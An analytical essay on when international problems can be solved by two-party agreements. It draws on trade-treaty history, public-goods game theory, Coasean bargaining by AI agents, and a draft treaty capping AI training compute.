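Europe once built a wide trading system out of two-country deals. On 23 January 1860, Britain and France signed the Cobden–Chevalier treaty. France ended its bans on British manufactured goods and capped most duties at 30%. Britain removed its barriers to all but 48 French products and sharply cut its duties on wine and brandy. Each country also promised the other most-favoured-nation treatment. Grossman reports that by 1875 governments had signed another 56 bilateral treaties and nearly all of Europe belonged to a low-tariff zone.

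Lampe (2009), in *Effects of Bilateralism and the MFN Clause on International Trade*, explains why France was at the centre of this. Britain gave its tariff cuts to everyone and so had little left to bargain with, while France kept its lower tariffs for countries that signed treaties. Belgian and Prussian exporters therefore faced worse terms in France than their British competitors, and their governments negotiated treaties of their own. Each new treaty left the remaining outsiders at a greater disadvantage, which gave them more reason to join. Of the 55 treaties Lampe examined, only 22 contained new tariff cuts. The other 33 just gave each side most-favoured-nation status, which extended to it cuts that others had negotiated.

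Historians disagree about how much trade the treaties created. Accominotti and Flandreau (2008), in *Bilateral treaties and the most-favored-nation clause*, found that they didn't expand trade. Lampe also found no clear effect on total trade, but when he divided it into 21 groups of goods, he found that exports of the products the treaties covered had grown. Negotiators had mostly cut tariffs on manufactured and luxury goods and ignored grain, where tariffs were already low.

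In *Revisiting the 'Cobden-Chevalier Network' Trade and Welfare Effects*, Timini (2021) argues that earlier researchers missed the effect because they looked only at international trade. If a treaty leads a French weaver to sell cloth in London instead of Lyon, data on foreign trade alone can't show the switch. When Timini left out domestic sales, he too found almost no effect. When he included them, the treaties raised trade between partners by 27% on average, and the original treaty raised trade between Britain and France by 64%. Including domestic sales seems the better test, although his figures for them are rough because he had to estimate them by subtracting each country's exports from its national income.

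In a model that Timini built on this average effect, outsiders lost little. Real income rose by 0.3% on average across the 24 countries he studied, and by 0.97% in the Netherlands. Among the countries left out, Denmark lost 0.04% and Greece lost 0.08%, the largest loss. Here the losses to outsiders were large enough to make some want to join, but far too small to cancel the members' gains. But protectionism returned around 1880, and governments began to repeal the treaties or make them less generous.

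### Do two-country deals help or hinder wider ones?

Economists have long argued over whether bilateral deals are "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for worldwide free trade. The strongest theoretical support for the "building blocks" view is a theorem by Kemp and Wan (1976). It shows that any group of countries can remove the tariffs between them and set a common outer tariff that leaves their trade with everyone else unchanged. Outsiders lose nothing, and the members gain enough in total to make each of them better off. The group could then add members in the same way until it included the whole world.

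The theorem shows that harmless deals exist, but not that governments will choose them. Krishna (1998) gives a reason to expect that they won't. Exporters with privileged access to a partner's market lose that privilege if the partner opens its market to everyone, so they have reason to oppose such an opening. In Krishna's model, the deals that divert the most trade attract the most political support, and they can prevent a worldwide agreement that would otherwise pass.

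The evidence is divided too. Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008) studied ten Latin American countries between 1990 and 2001. When these countries cut a tariff for their preferred partners, they tended to cut it later for outsiders as well, except in customs unions, whose members all charge outsiders the same tariff. But Limão (2006) found that in the Uruguay Round, the United States made smaller tariff cuts on goods it already imported from preferred partners than on other, similar goods. Both results could be right, since the United States may have wanted to keep its preferences valuable because it had granted some of them for political reasons, while the Latin American countries were opening their economies anyway.

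An AI system would be well suited to finding the kind of deal Kemp and Wan describe, since it could search thousands of tariff lines for a package that leaves outsiders' trade unchanged. But the two governments would have to ask for such a package, and an industry that profits from trade diversion would prefer that they didn't.

### Trades that no pair can make

A web of two-country deals can fall short even if no deal affects an outsider. Maggi (1999), in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, shows this with a three-country model in which each pair trades goods that the third country neither makes nor wants, so trade diversion can't happen.

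The problem in his model is unequal power. The stronger country in a pair is the one that would lose less from a trade war. The weaker country can't threaten much harm, so it can't get the stronger one to open its market very far. Suppose A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Each country is strong in one relationship and weak in the other, but it can't use its strength in one to get a better deal in the other.

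Suppose country A wants a concession from country B, B wants one from country C, and C wants one from A. Each concession is a gain of 3 for the country that receives it and a loss of 1 for the country that makes it. No two countries can swap concessions, because in every pair one has nothing the other wants. If all three negotiate together, each can make one concession and receive one, for a net gain of 2 each and 6 in total.

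Cash payments would solve the simple example, since A could pay B for the concession it wants. Maggi finds that payments help in his model but can't fully replace joint enforcement, in which third countries also punish a state that breaks its word. An institution like the WTO makes joint enforcement possible by checking whether a violation occurred and telling everyone. Otherwise, a third country may not know whether a new safety rule for imported toys is a genuine safety measure or a disguised trade barrier.

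Maggi also found that joint enforcement adds nothing when power is balanced, and that third countries need to threaten only strong states that cheat weak ones, with no more force than necessary. The historical evidence is thin, and he acknowledges that his cases are anecdotes. In one, GATT members threatened the United States in 1951 with severe collective sanctions over its quotas on dairy products, most of which came from the Netherlands. But he also acknowledges that the members had never imposed such sanctions.

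AI support for separate pairs wouldn't recover these losses, because each pair in Maggi's model already reaches the best deal available to it. A mediator that heard from all three countries could find the circular trade, so adoption would have to extend beyond pairs, but only to those three countries.

### Alliances, cartels and secret pacts

When a trade deal harms outsiders, the harm is usually accidental, but harming an outsider can be the purpose of a security deal. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided Poland and much of eastern Europe between them. Within four weeks both had invaded Poland. The two governments jointly gained a lot by their own standards, and a mediator judging only by their interests would have counted the pact as a success.

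*Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes this as partial coordination. The people who suffer, such as the victims of an aggressive alliance, are outside the cooperating group. He argues that in such cases a group betrays a larger group, "often the world as a whole," unlike the usual picture of one selfish individual betraying a group.

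Some alliances work differently. A defensive alliance may deter an attack and so keep the peace for its members' neighbours too, or it may frighten a third state into buying more weapons. Better negotiation makes both kinds of alliance easier to form.

Cartels are also hard to organise without help. Suppose several oil-exporting states want to raise the price by selling less. They have to agree on a quota for each state, although none wants to reveal how badly it needs the money, and each is then tempted to sell more than its share. A confidential mediator could help them set the quotas, and an AI monitor could watch for cheating. Importers would pay for the members' gains and lose more than the members gained, because some oil worth buying at the old price would stay in the ground.

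*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) considers how to apply the usual remedies for collusion, such as audits, penalties and leniency for members who confess, to AI systems. But people can easily copy or modify an AI agent, which makes it hard to punish, and agents may learn to avoid detection. It is also difficult to tell harmful collusion from useful cooperation (the "boundary problem"). These remedies are even weaker between states, since no competition authority can fine them. Deals also become easier to keep secret if an AI system does work that would once have involved dozens of officials, any of whom might have talked to a journalist.

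The United Nations Charter discourages secret treaties by requiring members to register their treaties for publication. A state can't rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body such as the International Court of Justice. But states that agree to divide up a neighbour are unlikely to take their agreement to court, so this penalty would do little to deter them.

### Is it wise to speed up such tools?

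Forethought acknowledges that confidential tools could help people fix prices, run crime rings or even plan coups, but still expects that developing some versions sooner would do more good than harm. It argues that the possible benefits are very large, and that the public could use the same tools to organise against cartels and plotters. Small groups with clear interests already coordinate fairly easily, so easier coordination might do more for large groups that currently can't. Forethought also thinks someone will almost inevitably build these tools, so careful people should get involved early enough to influence the design. It sees little potential for misuse in some cases, such as tools that help a group reach a decision openly.

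The last point is the most convincing, but it doesn't cover the tool that rival states need most, a mediator they would use because it keeps their secrets. Forethought discusses the dilemma this creates for its own networking tool. Governments and companies can use sensitive information for surveillance if it is widely available, but criminals can collude if it is completely private. Forethought suggests controlling who can see which information, but says it isn't sure how best to solve the problem.

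Organising against a harmful pact also takes time, and the victims may not know that it exists. Poland could not negotiate a response to a protocol it hadn't seen. Even if these tools are inevitable, that is a weak reason to hurry, because early work can improve them but can also let an aggressive alliance use them sooner.

The balance of benefit and harm may depend on a few extreme cases. Suppose AI support leads to ten harmless deals worth 2 each and one pact that gives its signatories 2 but leaves an outsider 22 worse off. The world's net gain is zero, although all eleven deals look equally good to those who signed them. Forethought says it isn't yet confident about which tools are best to build and hasn't seen convincing analysis from anyone else.

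As a safeguard, the mediator could estimate how each possible deal would affect other states and refuse to propose any that would clearly harm one. This would barely restrict talks between two fisheries ministries. It would mostly prevent careless harm, since two states planning an invasion would use a different mediator. That would still be worthwhile, because carelessness seems to be more common than deliberate harm in areas like fishing and trade.

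### Deals that help outsiders

Some deals are worth more to the world than to the states that sign them. A war sends refugees into neighbouring countries and interrupts shipments of grain and fuel to distant ones. If a settlement is worth 1,000 to two rivals because it prevents a war, that figure leaves out the losses their neighbours avoid. If the rivals have nuclear weapons, those losses could easily be larger than the rivals' own.

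Peace between two states can come at a third's expense. The 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union kept them from fighting each other for almost two years and left both free to attack other countries. The effect of a settlement on other states therefore depends partly on whether it gives away something that belongs to one of them, and on what the two states plan to do with the troops they no longer need on their shared border.

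Agreements to prevent accidents are much less likely to have this problem. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from provoking each other at sea. Two states could similarly promise to warn each other if one of their AI systems malfunctions in a way that might look like an attack. Neither would gain anything from a third state, and a country that lies between them would be safer even though it hadn't signed.

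## Which problems cannot be split into two-party deals?

A problem is decomposable if separate two-party agreements can solve it and each agreement is worth signing regardless of what other states do. The risk of an accidental clash between two navies is decomposable, because the two governments can make both sides safer by setting up a hotline. Climate change is much harder to split up, because two states that cut their emissions pay the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone. An AI mediator that finds the best deal for each pair of states will not help if that deal is always to do nothing.

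### A deal that no pair would sign

Besides their model of trade, Barrett and Dannenberg describe one in which countries decide whether to contribute to a global public good, such as a stable climate. With the numbers from their experiment, a country that doesn't contribute gets 5, plus 2 for every contribution that others make. A country that contributes gives up the 5 and gets 2 for every contribution, including its own.

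Suppose ten states face this choice.

| States contributing | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 65 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 80 |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 95 |
| 9 | 18 | 23 | 185 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 200 |

If all ten states contribute, their total rises by 150. But a state always gets 3 more by not contributing, whatever the others do. Two states that contribute alone get 4 each, less than the 5 they had. Even a perfect mediator would find no deal for them, because they would have nothing to gain even if they shared all their information and considered every possible trade.

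Each contribution costs the contributor 5 and gives 2 to each of the ten states, or 20 altogether. If two states signed a deal to contribute, they would lose 2 between them and the other eight would gain 32 in total.

Two-party deals are poorly suited to cutting emissions, even though the cuts add up physically. Each state compares the cost of cutting with its own share of the benefit, and most of the benefit goes to states outside the deal. In the trade model, by contrast, a country can keep its tariff against any country that doesn't lower its own.

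### Why stable agreements stay small

Three states in the example can gain by contributing together, which two can't. Each of the three gets 6 instead of 5. Their agreement is also self-enforcing, meaning that it holds without a higher authority because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If one member left, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing to contribute, so they would stop too, and the state that left would fall back to 5. A fourth state would get 8 as a member, but it already gets 11 as an outsider. The agreement therefore stops at three members and adds 45 of the possible 150.

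*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) gives the general rule. If contributing costs a country *c*, and each contribution is worth *d* to every country that contributes, the number of members is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. In the example, *c*/*d* is 2.5, so there are three members. The next table keeps *d* at 2 and varies *c*.

| Cost of contributing | Members of the agreement | Gain if all ten contribute | Gain from the agreement |
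|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 170 | 34 |
| 5 | 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 13 | 7 | 70 | 49 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All ten states sign only when there is hardly anything to gain. In an extreme example from Barrett, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gives up 149 to receive 150. He concludes that countries can sustain a global agreement only when it "isn't really needed".

Barrett explains why nobody would believe a threat by the ten states to abandon the whole agreement if anyone left. After one state leaves, the other nine can get 18 each by carrying on or 5 each by stopping, so they would carry on, and the state that left would get 23. The threat works with three members only because the remaining two would prefer to stop. Diplomats who can talk to each other will notice that carrying out the threat would hurt their own states, and they will renegotiate. A good AI mediator might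 make this problem worse, since within minutes it would find the nine states a better option than carrying out their threat.

Better monitoring doesn't solve the problem either. Barrett also considers the case where states keep every promise they sign, and finds that this doesn't make the agreement any larger when the cost of contributing is fixed, as it is here. A state that doesn't want to contribute can refuse to sign. AI that verified compliance perfectly would make members more trustworthy, but it would give outsiders no reason to join.

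Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But its success is weak evidence that a treaty could work where each country would rather leave the effort to others. Barrett argues that a ban on these chemicals was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty's harder tasks were to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries that hadn't signed.

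The result that only three states contribute holds only if there is a single agreement. The seven outsiders could also form groups of their own, because any three states that contribute together gain 1 each compared with not contributing, whatever the other states do. Three separate groups of three would leave one state out and produce a total gain of 135 out of a possible 150. If contributing cost 3 instead of 5, even pairs would gain, and five separate pairs could achieve full cooperation.

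In this model, a public-good problem can be split among groups if each group is large enough for its members' own benefits to cover their costs. An AI mediator might be very useful for forming such groups. But each state would still rather be the one left out, which gets 23 while the nine contributors get 18 each, so the states may all wait for others to go first. The groups' small gains could also disappear if the cost were slightly higher or if some of the polluting industry moved to the tenth state.

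Real states also differ in size and in what they stand to lose. If two large states each valued every contribution at 3 rather than 2, they would get 6 each by contributing together and could sign without the others. Barrett assumes identical countries, so his rule is a poor guide to how many real states would join a particular treaty. It is more useful for explaining why an agreement can stop growing long before capturing most of the possible gains.

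### When everyone has to take part

Free riding is less of a problem when a benefit depends on the smallest contribution, as on Hirshleifer's island, or on contributions reaching a minimum. But in these cases, two participants can achieve very little if the others do nothing.

Students in a Vienna laboratory played both kinds of game in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens, worth €6 in total, and could put any number of them into a common pool. If the group missed its target, everyone lost €15. In the weakest-link version, every student had to put in at least 15 tokens. In the threshold version, the group needed 150 tokens in total, no matter who supplied them.

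Contributing 15 tokens cost a student €3.50, which was well worth paying to avoid losing €15. Every token in the pool also paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If only two students contributed 15 tokens each, each would get €1.50 back from the pool and end up €2 worse off than if they had kept their tokens. They would also still lose the €15.

Before choosing, the students told each other how much they planned to contribute, without being bound by it. Nine of the ten weakest-link groups then reached the target, compared with six of the ten threshold groups. In an earlier round without these announcements, only about 30% of groups succeeded in either version. The weakest-link groups may have done better because no student could expect others to make up for a small contribution. In the threshold version, 14% of students put in fewer than 15 tokens, which forced others in their group to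 put in more.

The results changed when the students did not know the exact target. In one version of the experiment, they knew only that it was between 10 and 20 tokens each, or between 100 and 200 for the group. The average chance of success was then 15% in the weakest-link groups and 50% in the threshold groups. Only 5% of the weakest-link students contributed nothing, but one of them was enough to ruin a group's chances.

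| Version | Target known, no announcements | Target known, with announcements | Target uncertain, with announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member must contribute enough | 30% | 90% | 15% |
| The group's total must be large enough | 30% | 60% | 50% |

The fall from 60% to 50% could easily be due to chance. In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg had found a much larger effect in an experiment with a group total. About 80% of groups succeeded when they knew the target, compared with 7% when they didn't. One possible reason the two experiments differ is that the students in Vienna mostly kept their word, while people in a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg contributed only about half of what they had pledged.

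AI could help a great deal with this kind of problem by estimating more precisely how much effort is enough, collecting every state's pledge and checking whether each state keeps it. If each state would act once it was confident that the others would too, better information may be all they need.

But full participation becomes much less likely as the group grows. If each participant independently has a 5% chance of contributing nothing, the chance that everyone contributes is about 60% for a group of ten and about 1 in 20,000 for the 193 members of the United Nations. The students also had the same stake in success, whereas a government at war may be unable to contribute, or may see an advantage in letting the effort fail.

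### Could cheap bargaining solve these problems?

People might solve many shared problems by bargaining if it were less expensive. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that a polluter and its neighbour could settle their dispute privately if they could negotiate easily. Depending on who had the legal right, either the polluter would pay for permission to pollute or the neighbour would pay the polluter to stop. With thousands of neighbours, the transaction costs of finding them all and agreeing on terms are too high, so governments usually make a rule instead.

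Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could remove most of this cost. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everybody has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents at once. If your child has asthma, your agent could charge diesel lorries more to enter your street, and a lorry's agent would instantly decide whether to pay or take another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost immediately and name a single price.

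If this worked between states, an agreement among 190 governments would be little harder to negotiate than one between two, so the distinction between two-party deals and larger ones would hardly matter.

Krier recognises that one person might block a deal by demanding an absurd price, and he proposes a bargaining club as the answer. If a developer wants to build in a residential neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, all the homeowners are paid at a common price, so Krier argues that exaggerating their minimum gains a homeowner nothing and might make the deal fail.

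This is too optimistic if every homeowner has to agree. The common price then has to satisfy whoever asks for the most, so that person can raise it by asking for more. Krier also suggests penalizing people who repeatedly make extreme demands, either by reducing their voting weight or by charging them a regular tax based on the price they claim. Those penalties could work in a city, but no authority can tax a state for refusing to sign a treaty.

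Krier acknowledges several related limits. A ruler can promise not to abuse their power and then break the promise, because nobody stands above the ruler to enforce it. His agents need courts to enforce their contracts. He also accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a deadly pathogen, and that governments have to prohibit such catastrophic risks rather than let people put a price on them. He says only that his system might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states.

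His case is much stronger for problems in which every party has something to trade. In Maggi's example, each of the three countries could make one concession and receive another, but no two of them could make a deal. An AI system could search for these circular trades among dozens of states, which diplomats would struggle to do by hand. Easier bargaining could therefore extend the benefits of negotiation from pairs to much larger groups, provided that each member needs the others' consent to get what it wants.

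### When states can stay away from the talks

Clean air cannot be split into two-party deals, because people who refuse to pay for it still breathe it. Krier lists his own unwillingness to help pay for a local park as a problem that easier bargaining could solve. But if his neighbours will fund the park without him, he may do best to keep his agent out of the discussion.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that previous accounts of Coasean bargaining overlooked people's choice of whether to take part. If bargaining is truly voluntary, people make that choice first, and only those who join then negotiate. Dixit and Olson assume that negotiation costs nothing and always produces the best result for the people in it. Even so, in their simple model of a public good, the outcome can range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient.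 Very small transaction costs are enough to eliminate the efficient outcome.

This can happen with the ten states. Suppose contributing again costs 5, each state decides separately whether to attend talks, and those that attend then agree on whatever is best for them as a group. A state gains by attending only if exactly two others attend, because it then completes a group of three and gets 6 instead of 5. If fewer than two others attend, there is no deal. If three or more others attend, they would have contributed anyway, so attending leaves it 3 worse off.

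If all ten states are equally likely to attend, each is indifferent between attending and staying away when that probability is about 11%. The chance that three or more attend, the minimum for any deal, is then about 8%. If attending lowers a state's payoff by as little as 0.05, one-hundredth of what a contributor gives up, no state will attend. An AI mediator can't help governments that never start negotiating, even if it makes bargaining free and instant.

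A mediator could try to fix this by inviting only three states. If all three accept, none has a reason to back out. But each of them would get 6 while every uninvited state would get 11, so each invited state would ask why it had to be one of the three.

*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two objections to Dixit and Olson's argument. One is that Coase's reasoning assumes clear property rights, which nobody has over a benefit they can't stop others from enjoying. The other is that Dixit and Olson's argument still allows some efficient outcomes, and it isn't obvious why people who can talk to each other would fail to choose one.

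The reply is an example that avoids both objections. Two families share an island with no electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The families would do best to buy the good cable together, which would leave each 8 better off.

But suppose one family refuses to take part. The other can buy a cable alone and later sell access for half of what it is worth to the neighbour. The buyer would end up with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheaper one, so it buys the cheaper one. The family that refused gets 10, more than the 8 it would have got by cooperating. The island ends up with a worse cable even though there are only two families, they have no secrets and bargaining costs nothing.

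Even a two-party deal can fail if each side hopes the other will go ahead alone. This risk doesn't apply to most of the deals that AI mediators might help with. Coase's examples involved one party harming another, and neither side could gain by avoiding the discussion. Two states in a border dispute are in much the same position, since neither can settle the border for the other.

The example also assumes that the family that refuses can't be drawn back into talks until its neighbour has bought a cable. Ellingsen and Paltseva acknowledge that part of this assumption is debatable. In practice, the neighbour would probably ask the family again before spending 25. A government may find it easier to stay out of talks than a family would, especially if it has promised its voters that it won't pay.

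### How often people refuse to take part

People refuse to take part less often than the theory predicts. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The results were not fully efficient, but they were more efficient than the theory had predicted, especially in bigger groups. This is encouraging for agreements among many states, although laboratory players risk only small sums and don't have to justify their choices to a parliament.

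Hong and Lim also let some players talk before deciding, and found little evidence that this helped them form an efficient group. In Vienna, talking had tripled the success rate of the weakest-link groups that knew their target. The difference makes sense because a student in Vienna who expected the other nine to contribute enough had every reason to do the same, while a player in Hong and Lim's game who expected enough others to take part had a reason to stay out. An AI system that helps people share their plans should therefore help much more when expecting others to contribute gives people a reason to join in than when it gives them a reason to stay out.

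A better mediator could even reduce participation. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) compares a perfect procedure, which always gives its participants the best result available to them as a group, with a simpler one in which participants give what they like. With two people, each is more likely to join the perfect procedure (95% versus 90% in the paper's example). As the group grows, people become less likely to join either, but participation in the perfect procedure falls further. If the group is large enough and its members value the shared benefit enough, they do better on average with the simpler procedure.

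The reason is that people who join the perfect procedure have to give more. Each person in the example starts with 10. If ten people join, each has to give 3. If those ten instead choose how much to give, each gives only about 0.4. The larger contributions make the procedure better for those inside it, but they also give outsiders more to enjoy for free.

But asking for less doesn't reliably attract members either. In an experiment reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), few people joined groups that required members to do everything that would benefit the group, and groups with easier requirements didn't attract more. More people joined, and they gave more, when each member could propose a minimum contribution and all members had to meet the lowest proposal. So an AI mediator might do better by asking states what they are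 willing to give than by presenting them with the ideal treaty.

### When negotiation costs aren't the obstacle

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a problem that easy bargaining wouldn't solve. In the model, companies save money by replacing workers with AI, but the laid-off workers then have less to spend on what the companies sell. If there are ten companies of equal size, each keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only a tenth of the resulting lost sales. Every company therefore automates more than is best for the group, even if all of them can see what is happening.

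If *M* of the *N* companies agree to choose the level of automation that is best for them together, they still automate too much, by

ℓ(1 − *M*/*N*)/*k*,

where ℓ is the spending lost for each automated task, and *k* measures how quickly the remaining tasks become harder to automate. This excess disappears only when every company joins.

Suppose an AI system costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half of their income on the companies' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. If *k* equals a worker's wage, ten companies acting separately will each automate 66.5% of their tasks, though they would all make more profit if they all stopped at 35%. If two of them make a deal, they will reduce their automation only to 63%. Each will gain about one-eightieth of what it would gain if all ten cooperated, while each of the eight companies outside the deal will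 gain four times as much as each company in it.

Unlike the pairs in the ten-state example, these two companies have a deal worth making, but it hardly affects the problem. A mediator could correctly report a gain for the pair even though their deal achieves almost none of the possible benefit.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for compensation. That would discourage some automation, but a company's workers can't bargain over the sales its rivals lose. They conclude that the main obstacle is the companies' incentives, not the cost of negotiating, and recommend a tax on each automated task.

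One of their reasons for expecting a voluntary agreement to fail is that companies can't observe how much their rivals are automating. This is partly because monitoring is difficult, and AI might make it easier. An agreement among all ten companies might then work if courts could enforce it, though each company would still prefer to stay out while the other nine signed. The model also predicts that companies will automate too little, rather than too much, if workers who lose their jobs soon find better-paid ones.

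### A test for decomposable problems

Four questions help to identify which problems AI could help states solve one pair at a time.

Whether a problem can be split into two-party deals depends mostly on whether two states can gain from a deal if nobody else changes what they do. If they can't, no mediator will find them an agreement. Even if they can, some of the problem may remain after every willing pair has signed.

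It also matters whether the two states can keep outsiders from benefiting. If they can't, some states will prefer to wait for others to act. This isn't always an obstacle. A hotline between two nuclear powers makes their neighbours safer too, but neither power can get the same protection by waiting for other states to set one up.

A deal can also fail because of leakage, when a restricted activity moves to or grows in places the restriction doesn't cover. If two states limit fishing in their own waters, their boats may catch more fish elsewhere.

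Finally, for some problems, a single state that refuses to join can easily undo everything the signatories have achieved. Adding more pairs won't be enough to solve these problems until the last important state joins.

| Problem | Can two states gain alone? | Can they exclude outsiders? | Does the activity move elsewhere? | Can one non-signer undo the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border dispute | Yes | Little to exclude them from | No | Rarely |
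| Crisis hotline | Yes | From the hotline, but not from the added safety | No | No |
| Sharing reports of incidents | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Disease eradication | Only from local control | No | The disease can spread | Yes |
| Emission cuts | Often not | No | Yes | A large one could |

A border dispute between two states is the clearest case where AI-assisted negotiation can help pair by pair, unless a third state claims the same land. The two governments suffer most of the harm from the conflict and would get most of the benefits of settling it.

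Two states can also gain immediately by sharing reports of incidents, such as accidents with AI systems or attacks on power grids. Each learns from the other's failures, and they can withhold the reports from states that offer nothing in return. The island families' problem could still arise if a third state waited for the other two to build an expensive reporting system and then asked to buy access, but the first two would have the system in the meantime.

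Disease eradication can only partly be split into two-party deals. Two neighbouring countries that vaccinate people on both sides of their border will have fewer cases, whatever happens elsewhere. But they can't safely stop vaccinating while the disease is still spreading in another country. AI-assisted talks could therefore help pairs control a disease long before every government cooperates, but the full savings from eradication would come only once the disease was gone everywhere.

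Emission cuts usually do worst on this test. If two states impose strict limits on their steelmakers, some production may move to a third state that has no limits. Even so, some deals that cut emissions are worth signing for other reasons. If the upstream state in the dam example sells its spare electricity to a neighbour that burns coal, the savings on fuel could pay for the power line, which would give the two states a reason to build it even if they didn't care about the climate.

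## Is a global limit on AI computing power such a problem?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and a compute limit would cap how many a developer may use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above such a cap. People who want a limit fear that a company or government will build an AI system that nobody can control. They would rather restrict what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Operations are easier to count, and the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide.

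As with emission cuts, the states that accept a limit on computing power bear the burden, and everyone shares the safety. But these states can refuse to sell chips to outsiders, while nobody can withhold a stable climate. How much two states could reduce the danger by themselves depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs and who else could obtain that much.

### What a draft treaty would restrict

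The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. A much longer draft by its governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sorts training runs by size. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

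| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, with inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, but developers could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training to them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They can perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would take two years to perform 10²⁴.

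Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low, to leave a wide margin, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

### Who would have to join

Scher and colleagues want every country to join, but they would put the United States and China in charge. The two would be the first members of an executive council, which could add others. Each could veto decisions, and together they could amend the agreement for everyone. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A French company training a medium-sized model in Lyon would therefore usually need American and Chinese permission. Other powerful states might well refuse to sign on those terms, and Scher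 and colleagues accept that such states will join only if it suits their interests.

The draft gives members 120 days after it enters into force to find and declare their large chip clusters. Its articles on governance, amendment and duration don't set a minimum number of members for entry into force, so the two leading states could apparently start alone.

States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, although they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If one of these states tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the others could still attack it afterwards.

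These rules make free riding much harder than in Barrett's climate model, where outsiders lose nothing. A country that wants AI chips for its hospitals would have a reason to join even if it cared little about superintelligence. The threat is weaker against a state that can make its own chips. It is also weaker against a state with nuclear weapons, because bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war.

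### One deal, three results

Suppose four states hold 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of the world's AI computing power, and the two largest agree to a limit. If risk is proportional to the computing power that remains unrestricted, their deal removes 75% of the risk.

Now suppose that a third of the restricted activity moves to the other two states. Their combined share of the total rises from 25% to 50%, so the deal removes only 50% of the risk. But if any unrestricted state with at least 10% of the activity can cause the catastrophe, the deal removes none of the risk, because each of those two states has enough.

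The next table extends the example to smaller and larger groups.

| States that accept the limit | Risk removed if proportional | Risk removed if a third of the activity moves | Risk removed if any holder of 10% is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 45% | 30% | 0% |
| Largest two | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Largest three | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is too pessimistic if it treats every state that could cause a catastrophe as one that will. If each of the four states independently had a 10% chance of causing one, the total risk would be about 34% without a deal and 19% with a deal that restrained the two largest. The deal would remove almost half the risk, even though both outsiders could still cause a catastrophe.

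The result also changes if a dangerous system needs more computing power. If it took 20% of the world's total, neither outsider would have enough, and the two-state deal would remove all of the risk. But if a third of the restricted activity then moved abroad and the outsiders shared it in proportion to their size, they would have 30% and 20%, enough for either to cause the catastrophe. This leakage would eliminate the deal's entire benefit, compared with a third of it when risk was proportional.

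### The case that two states are almost enough

Very few companies can make the chips that a large AI project needs. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips in 2025, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three factories could run the production process used for most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML made a machine essential for printing the most advanced circuits, and two or three companies dominated the supply of the special memory used in AI chips.

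A new competitor would find this supply chain hard to copy, especially in secret. AI chips also typically last only a few years, so an outsider that could no longer buy them would gradually lose its computing power. If the United States and China agreed to a limit and these suppliers stopped selling to everyone else, the remaining states might never have enough chips to undermine the limit.

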